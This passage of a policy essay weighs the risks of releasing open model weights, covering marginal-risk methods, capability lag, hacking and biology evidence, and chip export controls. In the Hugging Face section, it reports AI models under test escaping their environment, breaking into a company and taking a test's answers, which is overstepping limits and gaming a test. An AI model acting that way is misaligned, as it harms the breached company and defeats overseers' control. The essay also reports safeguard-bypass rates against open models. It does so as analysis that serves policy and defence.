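Alexander acknowledges that attacks may be so rare, and AI progress so fast, that no early attack provides a warning. Suppose, with invented figures, that someone attempts a biological attack once every five years on average, and that AI takes two years to go from doubling an attack's effect to multiplying it by a thousand. If attempts come at random, the chance that none falls within those two years is about 67 percent. Alexander also expects AI to make attempts more frequent. At one a year, the chance of no warning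 falls to about 14 percent, which is still high for a danger on this scale.

Another weakness of Alexander's plan is that a ban after the first disaster would not remove the weights already in circulation. By then developers might have published several models more capable than the one used in the attack. He takes some comfort from closed models being about six months ahead of open ones, which gives closed-model developers time to warn everyone else. Raschka estimates that by December the lead over the best open model was closer to three months.

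Safety advocates can support tests now while waiting to seek a ban. Alexander says they may back policies that are good for other reasons but incidentally harm open weights, provided they admit the harm. Mandatory testing of all highly capable models, open and closed, could be one such policy.

### Buterin's defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also distrusts concentrated power. In November 2023 he answered Andreessen's manifesto with an essay, *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that technology has done enormous good but argued that its direction matters as well as its speed. He proposed "defensive accelerationism", or d/acc, which means speeding up work on technologies that help defenders more than attackers and do not require a central authority to run them. His examples include vaccines and better indoor air to protect against pandemics,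 and more secure software to protect against hackers. He fears both an AI that escapes human control and a small group that uses AI to control everyone else.

Under this approach, whether to release a model's weights depends on what the model can do. The approach favors releasing a model that mainly helps programmers find and repair flaws. Until better defenses exist, it weighs against releasing one that helps people make pathogens. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, Buterin preferred legal liability as a first step. If that proved too weak, he suggested giving the world a means to cut its available computing power sharply for a year or two. He accepts this drastic measure despite his libertarian sympathies because he takes the risk seriously.

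In its framework, Anthropic also calls for investment in defenses, such as disease surveillance and stockpiles, and warns that they take years to build. Testing models before release could provide some of that time. Fewer models would have to fail the tests once better defenses were in place.

### What result would stop a release, and who would decide

The June framework contains Anthropic's fullest answer. It lists four findings on which a government agency could act:

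- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the model's safeguards in place.

The harm in the last case could involve biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, or automated research that makes any of these worse. The framework does not quantify "significant". It also leaves open whether the agency could impose a penalty itself or would have to sue. It suggests temporary emergency orders that would lapse unless a court upheld them. Anthropic had thus listed something close to what Mowshowitz wants four months before the leak.

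For open weights, evaluators should count only the safeguards that survive an attacker's attempts to remove them. In a usable biology test, evaluators might remove the model's refusals, give it to novices, and compare their success at a difficult laboratory task with that of a group using the internet and existing models. If success rose from 5 to 30 percent, the developer would have to keep the weights private, but a rise from 5 to 6 percent would not be enough to require this. These percentages are invented, and neither Anthropic nor Özcan and colleagues have proposed such a threshold. Until someone does, developers cannot know in advance what they must avoid, and critics can reasonably suspect that officials will change the threshold.

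Everyone who could decide whether a model is safe to release has a weakness. Developers know their models best but have money at stake. Evaluators may go easy on the companies that pay them, officials may punish a company they dislike, and judges lack scientific training. The most defensible arrangement would divide the work. An agency would publish the threshold after consulting outside scientists, and licensed evaluators would run the tests. The agency could delay a release for a few weeks while a court reviewed the evidence.

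No American court could stop Moonshot from publishing model weights in Beijing. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work and that the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible, because a pandemic would threaten China too.

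## How much risk open release adds

A test before release is most useful if it measures how much the model would add to what attackers can already do. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating this marginal risk, based on how computer security specialists analyze threats.

### Six steps for estimating marginal risk

The paper applies the steps to automated vulnerability detection, which means using software to find security flaws in other software:

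1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. People looking for flaws to exploit range from lone hackers to governments.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Attackers already had free toolkits and "fuzzers", programs that feed software odd inputs until something breaks. An attacker also needs only one flaw, while a defender has to worry about all of them.
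3. Establish the existing defenses. Companies layer their protections so that one flaw does not expose everything, scan their own code, and pay outsiders who report bugs.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. In early 2024, the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used one to automate the search for flaws.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use the same models to check code and to watch their systems for signs of an attack.
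6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and would invest in using them. It also assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defense.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. When they applied the same steps to fake sexual images of real people, they judged the marginal risk to be considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and someone with no skill could then run the adapted model on a phone. Victims had already suffered, and the available defenses were weak.

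"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" (2024) sets out six steps for assessing how much risk open models add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. It applies them to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and finds that six had not completed all the steps. Those six might still be right about the danger, but on their own they do not show that open models increase it.

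The framework does not weigh the harm of a release against its benefits, and it cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The paper also sets aside scenarios in which AI takes over. Its conclusion about hacking depended on the assumptions in the sixth step, which are harder to defend now that models are much more capable.

### A worked example

Marginal risk is the difference between two forecasts:

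Marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers cause 10 serious break-ins a month with the tools they already have. A company develops a closed model that can find many new flaws. The company denies attackers access but lets defenders use the model to repair their software, which takes eight months. Five months after the closed model appears, a second company has an equally capable model and must decide whether to publish the weights. If it does, attackers will cause 50 break-ins a month until defenders finish their repairs.

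Over the first year, publication would mean three months with 50 break-ins each and nine months with 10, a total of 240. Without publication, the total would be 120. The release therefore adds 120 break-ins, or 40 for each month between publication and the end of the repairs. The result changes with the capability lag, which is the time the open model takes to match the closed one, and with the speed of the defenders:

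| Time defenders need | Break-ins added with a five-month lag | Break-ins added with a three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0 | 40 |
| 8 months | 120 | 200 |
| 24 months | 760 | 840 |

If defenders need eight months to prepare, cutting the lag before the weights are released from five months to three increases the added harm by two-thirds. If they need two years, the increase is only about a tenth, because the weights come out long before anyone is ready either way. A short lead is therefore most valuable where defenders work quickly.

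The figure of 120 could also be too high. If a third company were going to publish an equally capable model two months later anyway, the second company's release would add only 80 break-ins. The release might also help defenders who could not get access to the closed model. If their work shortened the repairs from eight months to seven, the release would again add 80.

### How far open models trail

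The lag is the easiest part of the example to measure. For each open model, Raschka counts the days from when a public closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability to when the open model's weights came out. By this measure, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026.

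A model's general ability may be a poor guide to how well it can hack. The most detailed estimate for hacking comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two open models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with older closed ones.

One test gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for a technically trained beginner to problems for someone with more than ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as the best closed models of February, a lag of four months. V4-Pro was five months behind.

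In the other test, the models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. They also lack the active defenders and alarms that protect a well-run company.

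AISI's combined estimate is that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The evaluators did not try hard to get the best out of the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports a similar figure from Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

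In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), an early joint assessment by the British institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 performed far worse than the newest closed models. On a simulated network attack, according to TechInformed, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies judged that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks on its own once someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

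All these comparisons use public models. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Open models therefore probably lag the best existing models by longer than the published estimates, but the extra months help defenders only if the laboratories share those models or the flaws they find.

Open models are also cheaper to run, which affects how many people can afford to attack. AISI calculated that a full run of the network test cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far as the other two.

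### Whether Mythos's abilities spread within weeks

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. The R Street Institute claims that others soon matched it, based mainly on results that the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got by running older open models in parallel. It adds that the Japanese developer Sakana AI reported matching Mythos with a similar system called Fugu.

The claim is more convincing for finding flaws than for exploiting them. Aisle's description of its open models, "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere", is about finding flaws. Security researchers could already find many of the same bugs by other means, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026), found that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, but that the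 jump in exploiting them was real and came about seven months ahead of the trend.

Open models took longer to catch up on exploitation. CAISI, the American testing body, judged GLM-5.2, released in June, significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In AISI's network test, it stalled about a third of the way through the attack. R Street writes that GLM-5.2 came within one percentage point of leading American models, which may be true of some benchmarks.

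Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, was a much closer match. According to *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026), the company announced it in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. It scored 84.5 percent on a test of finding known flaws, higher than Anthropic's Fable 5. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview can.

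Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, so their assessment needs support from someone with different interests. Lambert (2026), a prominent defender of open models, agrees in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 crossed the threshold that had made Mythos alarming. Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag is more cautious. If the lag is counted back from GLM-5.3's release, the model was level with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview appeared.

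The restriction therefore gave defenders nearly five months before an open model could do similar work. During that time, the organizations with access to Mythos found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. R Street is right that Anthropic could not contain the ability for long, but the company had said it wanted only a temporary lead.

Lambert doubts that the lead mattered much. He argued in the autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. When he made the argument, GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. But defenders had spent months repairing software before GLM-5.3 arrived, so its effects cannot show what an equally capable model would have done in April. In the worked example with eight months of repairs,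 publishing the model on the first day would add 320 break-ins, compared with 120 after a five-month wait.

### How much protection is lost

The risk added by releasing a model's weights also depends on how well safeguards work on closed models. According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu screened risky requests to GLM-5.3, monitored what the model was doing, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with a downloaded copy, and users can often undo it.

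In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. AISI reports that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open models. These results suggest that an attacker who switches from a well-protected closed model to an open one avoids a real obstacle.

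Some closed services do much less to stop misuse. Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 through several providers, including Zhipu, to build attacks on a web browser, and none of the providers refused or intervened. At least in that experiment, keeping the weights private would not have stopped an attacker who could use Zhipu's service. Defenders also look for security flaws as part of their ordinary work, so a provider cannot easily tell which customers mean harm, a difficulty Kapoor and colleagues foresaw in 2024.

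Safeguards that survived retraining would reduce the harm a release could do. AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety, but several used together could meaningfully reduce the risk. In the worked example, safeguards that permanently stopped half of the extra attacks would prevent 60 break-ins if defenders needed eight months and 380 if they needed two years. Such safeguards would therefore be especially valuable against dangers that take a long time to defend against.

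### Attack and defense in software

The browser experiment gives the best evidence of what an open model can do against software people actually use. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studies the "patch gap", the time between a developer publishing the code for a security fix and users receiving the update. A skilled reader can use the published fix to find the flaw. The open-source tradition values public code because outsiders can check it, but public code also gives attackers this opening.

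Working offline, GLM-5.3 produced successful attacks on all six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. Opening a malicious web page would have been enough to expose files on a user's computer. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attempt took 12. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the researchers had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and earlier trials.

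The experiment also shows some limits on attackers. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after the researchers had spent about as much money. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla fixed after the researchers reported it. Lambert points out that a real attacker would also have to get people to visit the page. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to send them out, and shorten the wait for updates. They do not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

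Zhipu argues that small security teams and open-source software developers should have advanced tools, not only the organizations that a closed developer selects. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, believes a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, considers this overstated. He argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

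Those who think AI favors attackers and those who think it favors defenders may both be right, but about different defenders. Firefox and Chrome now get weekly updates, and their developers can use an open model to look for flaws before attackers do. A hospital depends on other companies to fix much of its software and may be slow to install the updates. Giving everyone the same model could therefore make browsers safer and hospitals less safe, and a single verdict on whether AI favors attack or defense would hide this difference.

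Criminals also gain from privacy. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worries that a gang could use a team of AI agents for every stage of a break-in, running them on its own computers where no provider can see them.

### What the Hugging Face incident shows

Both sides cite a July 2026 incident in which closed OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while being tested. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, running with reduced refusals and without the filters OpenAI uses in its products. They exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then entered Hugging Face's production systems and took the answers to the hacking test they had been given.

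The incident shows that models with weak safeguards can break into a real company without seeing its source code. If a developer published a model with the same abilities, anyone with enough computing power could use it with equally few restrictions. But the incident does not show that open models could already do this. Kimi K3, the strongest new open model that month, completed only about half of the simulated network attack.

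SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stresses that the models used familiar techniques, but with new speed and autonomy. Once the models could run code on Hugging Face's machines, most of what they did next relied on exposed passwords and similar credentials. Familiar precautions, such as credentials that expire quickly and give access to very little, would therefore still help.

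The case for open models rests on how Hugging Face responded. Its investigators had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The closed models' filters blocked this work because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. None of the attack data or stolen credentials left the company's systems.

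This is good evidence that open models can help defenders, but the size of the benefit, like that of the risk, depends on the alternatives. A company that already had special access to a closed model might have managed without GLM-5.2. OpenAI has a program that gives such access for security work, and it admitted Hugging Face after the break-in. But special access requires the provider's approval and means sending sensitive data to another company. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, advises defenders to have one ready before an attack. It also says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

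### Biological misuse

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues found only weak evidence that open models add to biological risk. Language models could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so could the internet. They cited two 2024 studies, by Mouton and colleagues and by Patwardhan and colleagues, that found models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack. They added that getting this information might not be a major barrier, since an attacker still has to turn it into a working weapon.

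Models have since become better at practical scientific work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that they outperform experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in chemistry and biology, on writing laboratory procedures, and on working out why an experiment has failed. The last matters because an experienced colleague can give much better help with a failed experiment than a search engine can. The 2024 findings about access to information are therefore less reassuring than they were. But a beginner may still be unable to carry out a model's expert advice, and comparing the quality of answers does not test whether they can.

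OpenAI carried out one of the few studies of the risks of a particular release before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company's researchers trained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biological and cyber misuse, then compared it with other open and closed models. Even after this training, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of biological risk.

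In its study, OpenAI tested what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into and compared the result with models people could already use. An estimate of marginal risk needs both steps. However, OpenAI was judging its own product, and the comparison included only models available in mid-2025. The study is evidence that releasing gpt-oss added little danger at the time, but it provides almost no evidence about the risk of releasing a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

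Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones also don't settle how much risk open release adds. AISI's trends report puts the general gap at four to eight months. If the gap were the same in biology, any dangerous ability in a closed model would soon appear in one that people could download. But AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other abilities, and a developer could deliberately make a model weaker at biology than at programming.

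Defenders gain much less from access to a model in biology than in software, because vaccines take much longer to deliver than software fixes. Biology therefore resembles the bottom row of the worked example, where waiting two more months made little difference. A brief delay would offer little protection against a model that substantially helped people make a pathogen, and a model that barely helped would not need one.

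### Results that should change minds

None of these studies counts real attacks that succeeded because someone had published a model's weights. AISI and Fasano et al. used simulations, and Ament et al. attacked their own copies of Firefox. Real cases are hard to count because victims often cannot identify the model the attacker used. When Hugging Face first disclosed its break-in, it did not know whether the attacker had used an open model or a closed one with its safeguards bypassed. It learned the answer because OpenAI investigated its own systems, but a criminal gang running a private copy of a model would not come forward.

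The benefits to defenders are just as uncertain. A selected group of organizations found the 10,000 vulnerabilities using Mythos, a closed model. Measuring the benefit of open models would require counting the flaws small teams repaired that they would otherwise have missed, and tracking how quickly users received the repairs.

A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October 2026 led some commentators to call the month "Black October". Lambert largely stood by his earlier view but admitted that he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. A rise in disclosures is easy to misread because it could mean either that attackers are gaining ground or that defenders are finding flaws first. The more useful figure is the share of flaws that attackers exploit before most users have the fix.

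If that share stayed flat during a year when anyone could download GLM-5.3, and serious break-ins did not rise, people who favor restrictions should lower their estimate of the danger from hacking. Defenders of open release should raise their estimate if investigators repeatedly traced hospital or power-grid failures to open models, particularly where closed services had refused the same requests. Lambert similarly distinguishes between technology companies having to work harder and public infrastructure failing.

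Nobody should wait for biological attacks before measuring how much risk open models add. Evaluators could measure it safely in a trial before release by giving novices a harmless task that requires laboratory skills similar to those needed for an attack. If novices with the strongest open model did no better than novices with the internet and the usual closed services, the case for withholding that model on biological grounds would be weak. If they did much better, people who want proof of marginal risk before accepting restrictions would have it. A reassuring result would apply only to the model tested, so researchers would have to repeat the trial after each large jump in ability.

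## Chip export controls and limits on Chinese models

The time defenders have before an open model catches up with closed ones depends partly on how fast its developer can train it, and training takes specialized chips. Compute controls are rules on those chips and the computing power they provide. They appeal to people who doubt that any law can control a file once it is public, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make.

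### How compute controls work

Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal rules on moving goods, services, technology, information and money across the border. A company that wants to ship powerful AI chips to certain countries needs a license from the Commerce Department, which can refuse. The department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that Americans may not supply with controlled technology without a license.

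An export license does not show where a chip goes after the first buyer receives it. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, a server maker, with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require checks on where exported chips are. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several methods, including pings, audits of the buyer's site, and certificates from an American company that still controls the chips.

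To ping a chip, a trusted server in a known place sends it a message and times the reply. A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because networks are often slow. Pings can therefore confirm that a chip is roughly where its buyer said, but they cannot locate a missing chip.

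President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, told developers to report models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train. CEPA's *Curbing Code* reported signs that officials would also base export rules for models on computing power. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens of training text, and then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, below the threshold. Training it on twice as much text would put it above. The number of operations is only a rough guide to danger, because better methods let developers get the same ability from fewer operations.

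A company that cannot buy chips may be able to rent them in another country. The Commerce Department told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in June 2026, would let the department regulate such remote access. By late November, American restrictions covered some advanced computing outside China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot AI* (2026).

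Licenses, location checks and cloud limits work before or during training by making it harder to assemble enough computing power. A reporting threshold only gives officials advance notice of a powerful model. None of these measures can recall published weights, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

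The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered advanced chips and the weights of some closed models but exempted published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that this left most open-source development outside the controls. The exemption made sense for weights that were already online, but it left American developers free to publish new ones. The Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule.

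### The GAIN AI Act and the Chip Security Act

The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to countries under an American arms embargo, including China. Its sponsors said American companies should not have to wait in line behind Chinese ones. Microsoft supported the bill, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025).

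Free traders objected that the GAIN AI Act was too broad. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* pointed out that the bill covered even older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. This is a good objection to the bill, which gave American buyers priority whether or not a particular chip was dangerous to export, but it is weaker against a rule that covers only the most powerful chips.

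The White House also resisted the bill. David Sacks, its AI adviser, urged Republican senators to drop it. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that the administration feared the bill would undermine a strategy of flooding world markets with American technology. The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of the annual defense bill, but Congress left it out of the final version that December. Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* called the omission a major win for Nvidia.

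Cyberlibertarians can object to the Chip Security Act because it would build a check on the owner into the hardware. Nvidia has made this objection in language familiar from the 1990s campaign against encryption rules: "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which quotes the slogan, replies that the bill's text rules out requiring a kill switch. A ping also shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is computing. But the bill would have the Commerce Department study further security methods, so it is reasonable to worry that later rules would demand more.

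Some supporters of free markets accept location checks on chips for national security. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* backs the bill as a way to stop smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues, on free-trade grounds, that officials who can verify where chips are will be able to approve more exports.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote, while Legis1 reported a vote of 42 to 0. In July, senators planned to add the bill to the next defense bill, along with two other measures against China's access to AI chips, according to *Tech* (2026), an article posted by Senator Jim Banks' office. As of October 15, the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's had cleared only a committee, according to Cooper and Burke's (2026) comparison of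 the two, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*.

### Anthropic and Nvidia on chips and distillation

Dario Amodei bases his case for chip controls on the scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power and data. Because China makes few advanced chips, he concludes that it cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He wants the US government to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. He is mainly concerned about an authoritarian government having the world's best AI, but he also expects the controls to slow the development of open models beyond the reach of American law.

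Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, partly defeats chip controls because it takes much less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic thinks China could get within a few months of American models this way, but does not think it could overtake them.

In July 2026 a White House official accused Moonshot of distilling American models and using banned Nvidia chips to build Kimi K3. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagreed (Stan 2026, *White House*). China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but said distillation was widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. Both statements could be true, since companies often distill their own large models into smaller ones. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reports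 that federal investigators found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

Nvidia loses sales when Washington restricts exports, and it gains customers when more people run their own models. Huang told Axios that excellent open-source models "should be used" (quoted in CNAS 2026). A public argument for selling to China is that buyers who cannot get American chips will turn to Chinese ones and help their makers improve. The Action Fund, which opposes Nvidia on location checks, concedes that broad restrictions drive demand for Chinese alternatives.

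These arguments concern different periods. Chinese chipmakers may need years to catch up, whereas a shortage of chips can delay a model now. Someone who expects the most dangerous advances in AI within a few years therefore has reason to side with Anthropic, even if Nvidia is right about the longer run. The two companies are much closer on distillation. By signing the July letter, Nvidia accepted targeted legal action against unlawful copying, which Amodei says he also wants.

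### The June order on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to public reports that Mayer Brown cites, an American company had warned officials that researchers could get past the models' guardrails and use their full hacking abilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, which led to the worldwide shutdown.

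The order depended on a new reading of the law that treated remote use of a model as an export, contrary to the department's earlier advice on cloud software. One rule it cited deals with military intelligence in particular countries, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

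On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5, and days later he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Anthropic restored Fable 5 with filters that blocked more hacking tasks and sent some routine coding to an older model. Anthropic also agreed to give the government access to future models before release. Officials thus secured early access to one company's models without a new law, the kind of improvised control that market libertarians complain about.

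### Limits on Chinese models after Kimi K3

The Trump administration was looking for ways to restrict Chinese open models before Kimi K3 was released. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese labs on the Entity List, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the hosts guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports.

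K3's success in July revived talk of a ban. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations against Chinese companies that covertly distilled American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) inferred from the administration's statements that it wanted to preserve open AI while acting against China. Officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models in early August, but Mozilla's technology chief said that by September they had decided against a ban.

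Being on the Entity List can hurt a developer that needs American chips, but it does not necessarily keep Americans from using the developer's models. Zhipu is on the list, and anyone can still download its GLM-5.3.

The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that in September, Congress advanced a House bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. On November 20, the Republican chairs of the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation, in which they had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best American ones, and that no American open model could compete on both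 price and performance.

The chairs compare these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying it after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report makes twelve recommendations, including an American open-weight program, an "AI bill of materials", and a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

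One weakness in the comparison with Huawei is that Beijing could not switch off downloaded weights, which a company can run without any further contact with their developer. The chairs have a better argument about future versions. Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models in July, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026). *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a plan to release basic models freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones in China. Under such controls, an American company that had built its products around a Chinese model might have to keep using an old version or pay to switch.

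### Whether chip limits widen the gap

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, but the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that the US lead shrank from as much as five years to a few months. Mahmood told the House select committee in April 2026 that Chinese models were about seven months behind. Raschka estimates that by December the best Chinese open model trailed by about three months. Writers for Lawfare call it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead.

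Although the gap narrowed, China might have caught up faster without the controls. Smuggling and distillation weakened them. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders estimate that China is about two years behind in computing power. If they are right, the controls may have held back China's computing power much more than its models, with developers making up most of the difference through efficiency, distillation or both.

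The newest evidence suggests that tighter limits could also slow the release of new models. Moonshot usually makes a major release about every six months, but it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). EconoTimes reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, may not appear until 2027.

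Suppose Moonshot were the only company publishing strong models and each one came out three months behind the best closed model. With a release every six months, the best open model would be three to nine months behind, or six on average. With a release every 12 months, it would be three to 15 months behind, or nine on average. The gap would grow less if another developer published a strong model in between, and more if the chip shortage also made each new model worse.

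The forecasts come from unnamed sources, and Moonshot's assumes a complete cutoff. Supporters of chip controls will have much better evidence than they have now if both companies' models are delayed in 2027 and the lag grows, but their case will be weaker if the models arrive on time despite the new limits.

Chip controls may also encourage open release. Cheung and Wang describe China's support for open weights as a deliberate response to its shortage of computing power. A similar shortage gave Moonshot a reason to publish K3. Tighter controls could therefore delay new Chinese models while making their developers more likely to publish them.

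### Whether a ban on business use would stop attackers

A recent case supports Amodei's view that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The House chairs cite public reports that someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks in late September and early October 2026, using an open-source Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. A ban on business use in the United States would not have stopped that attacker.

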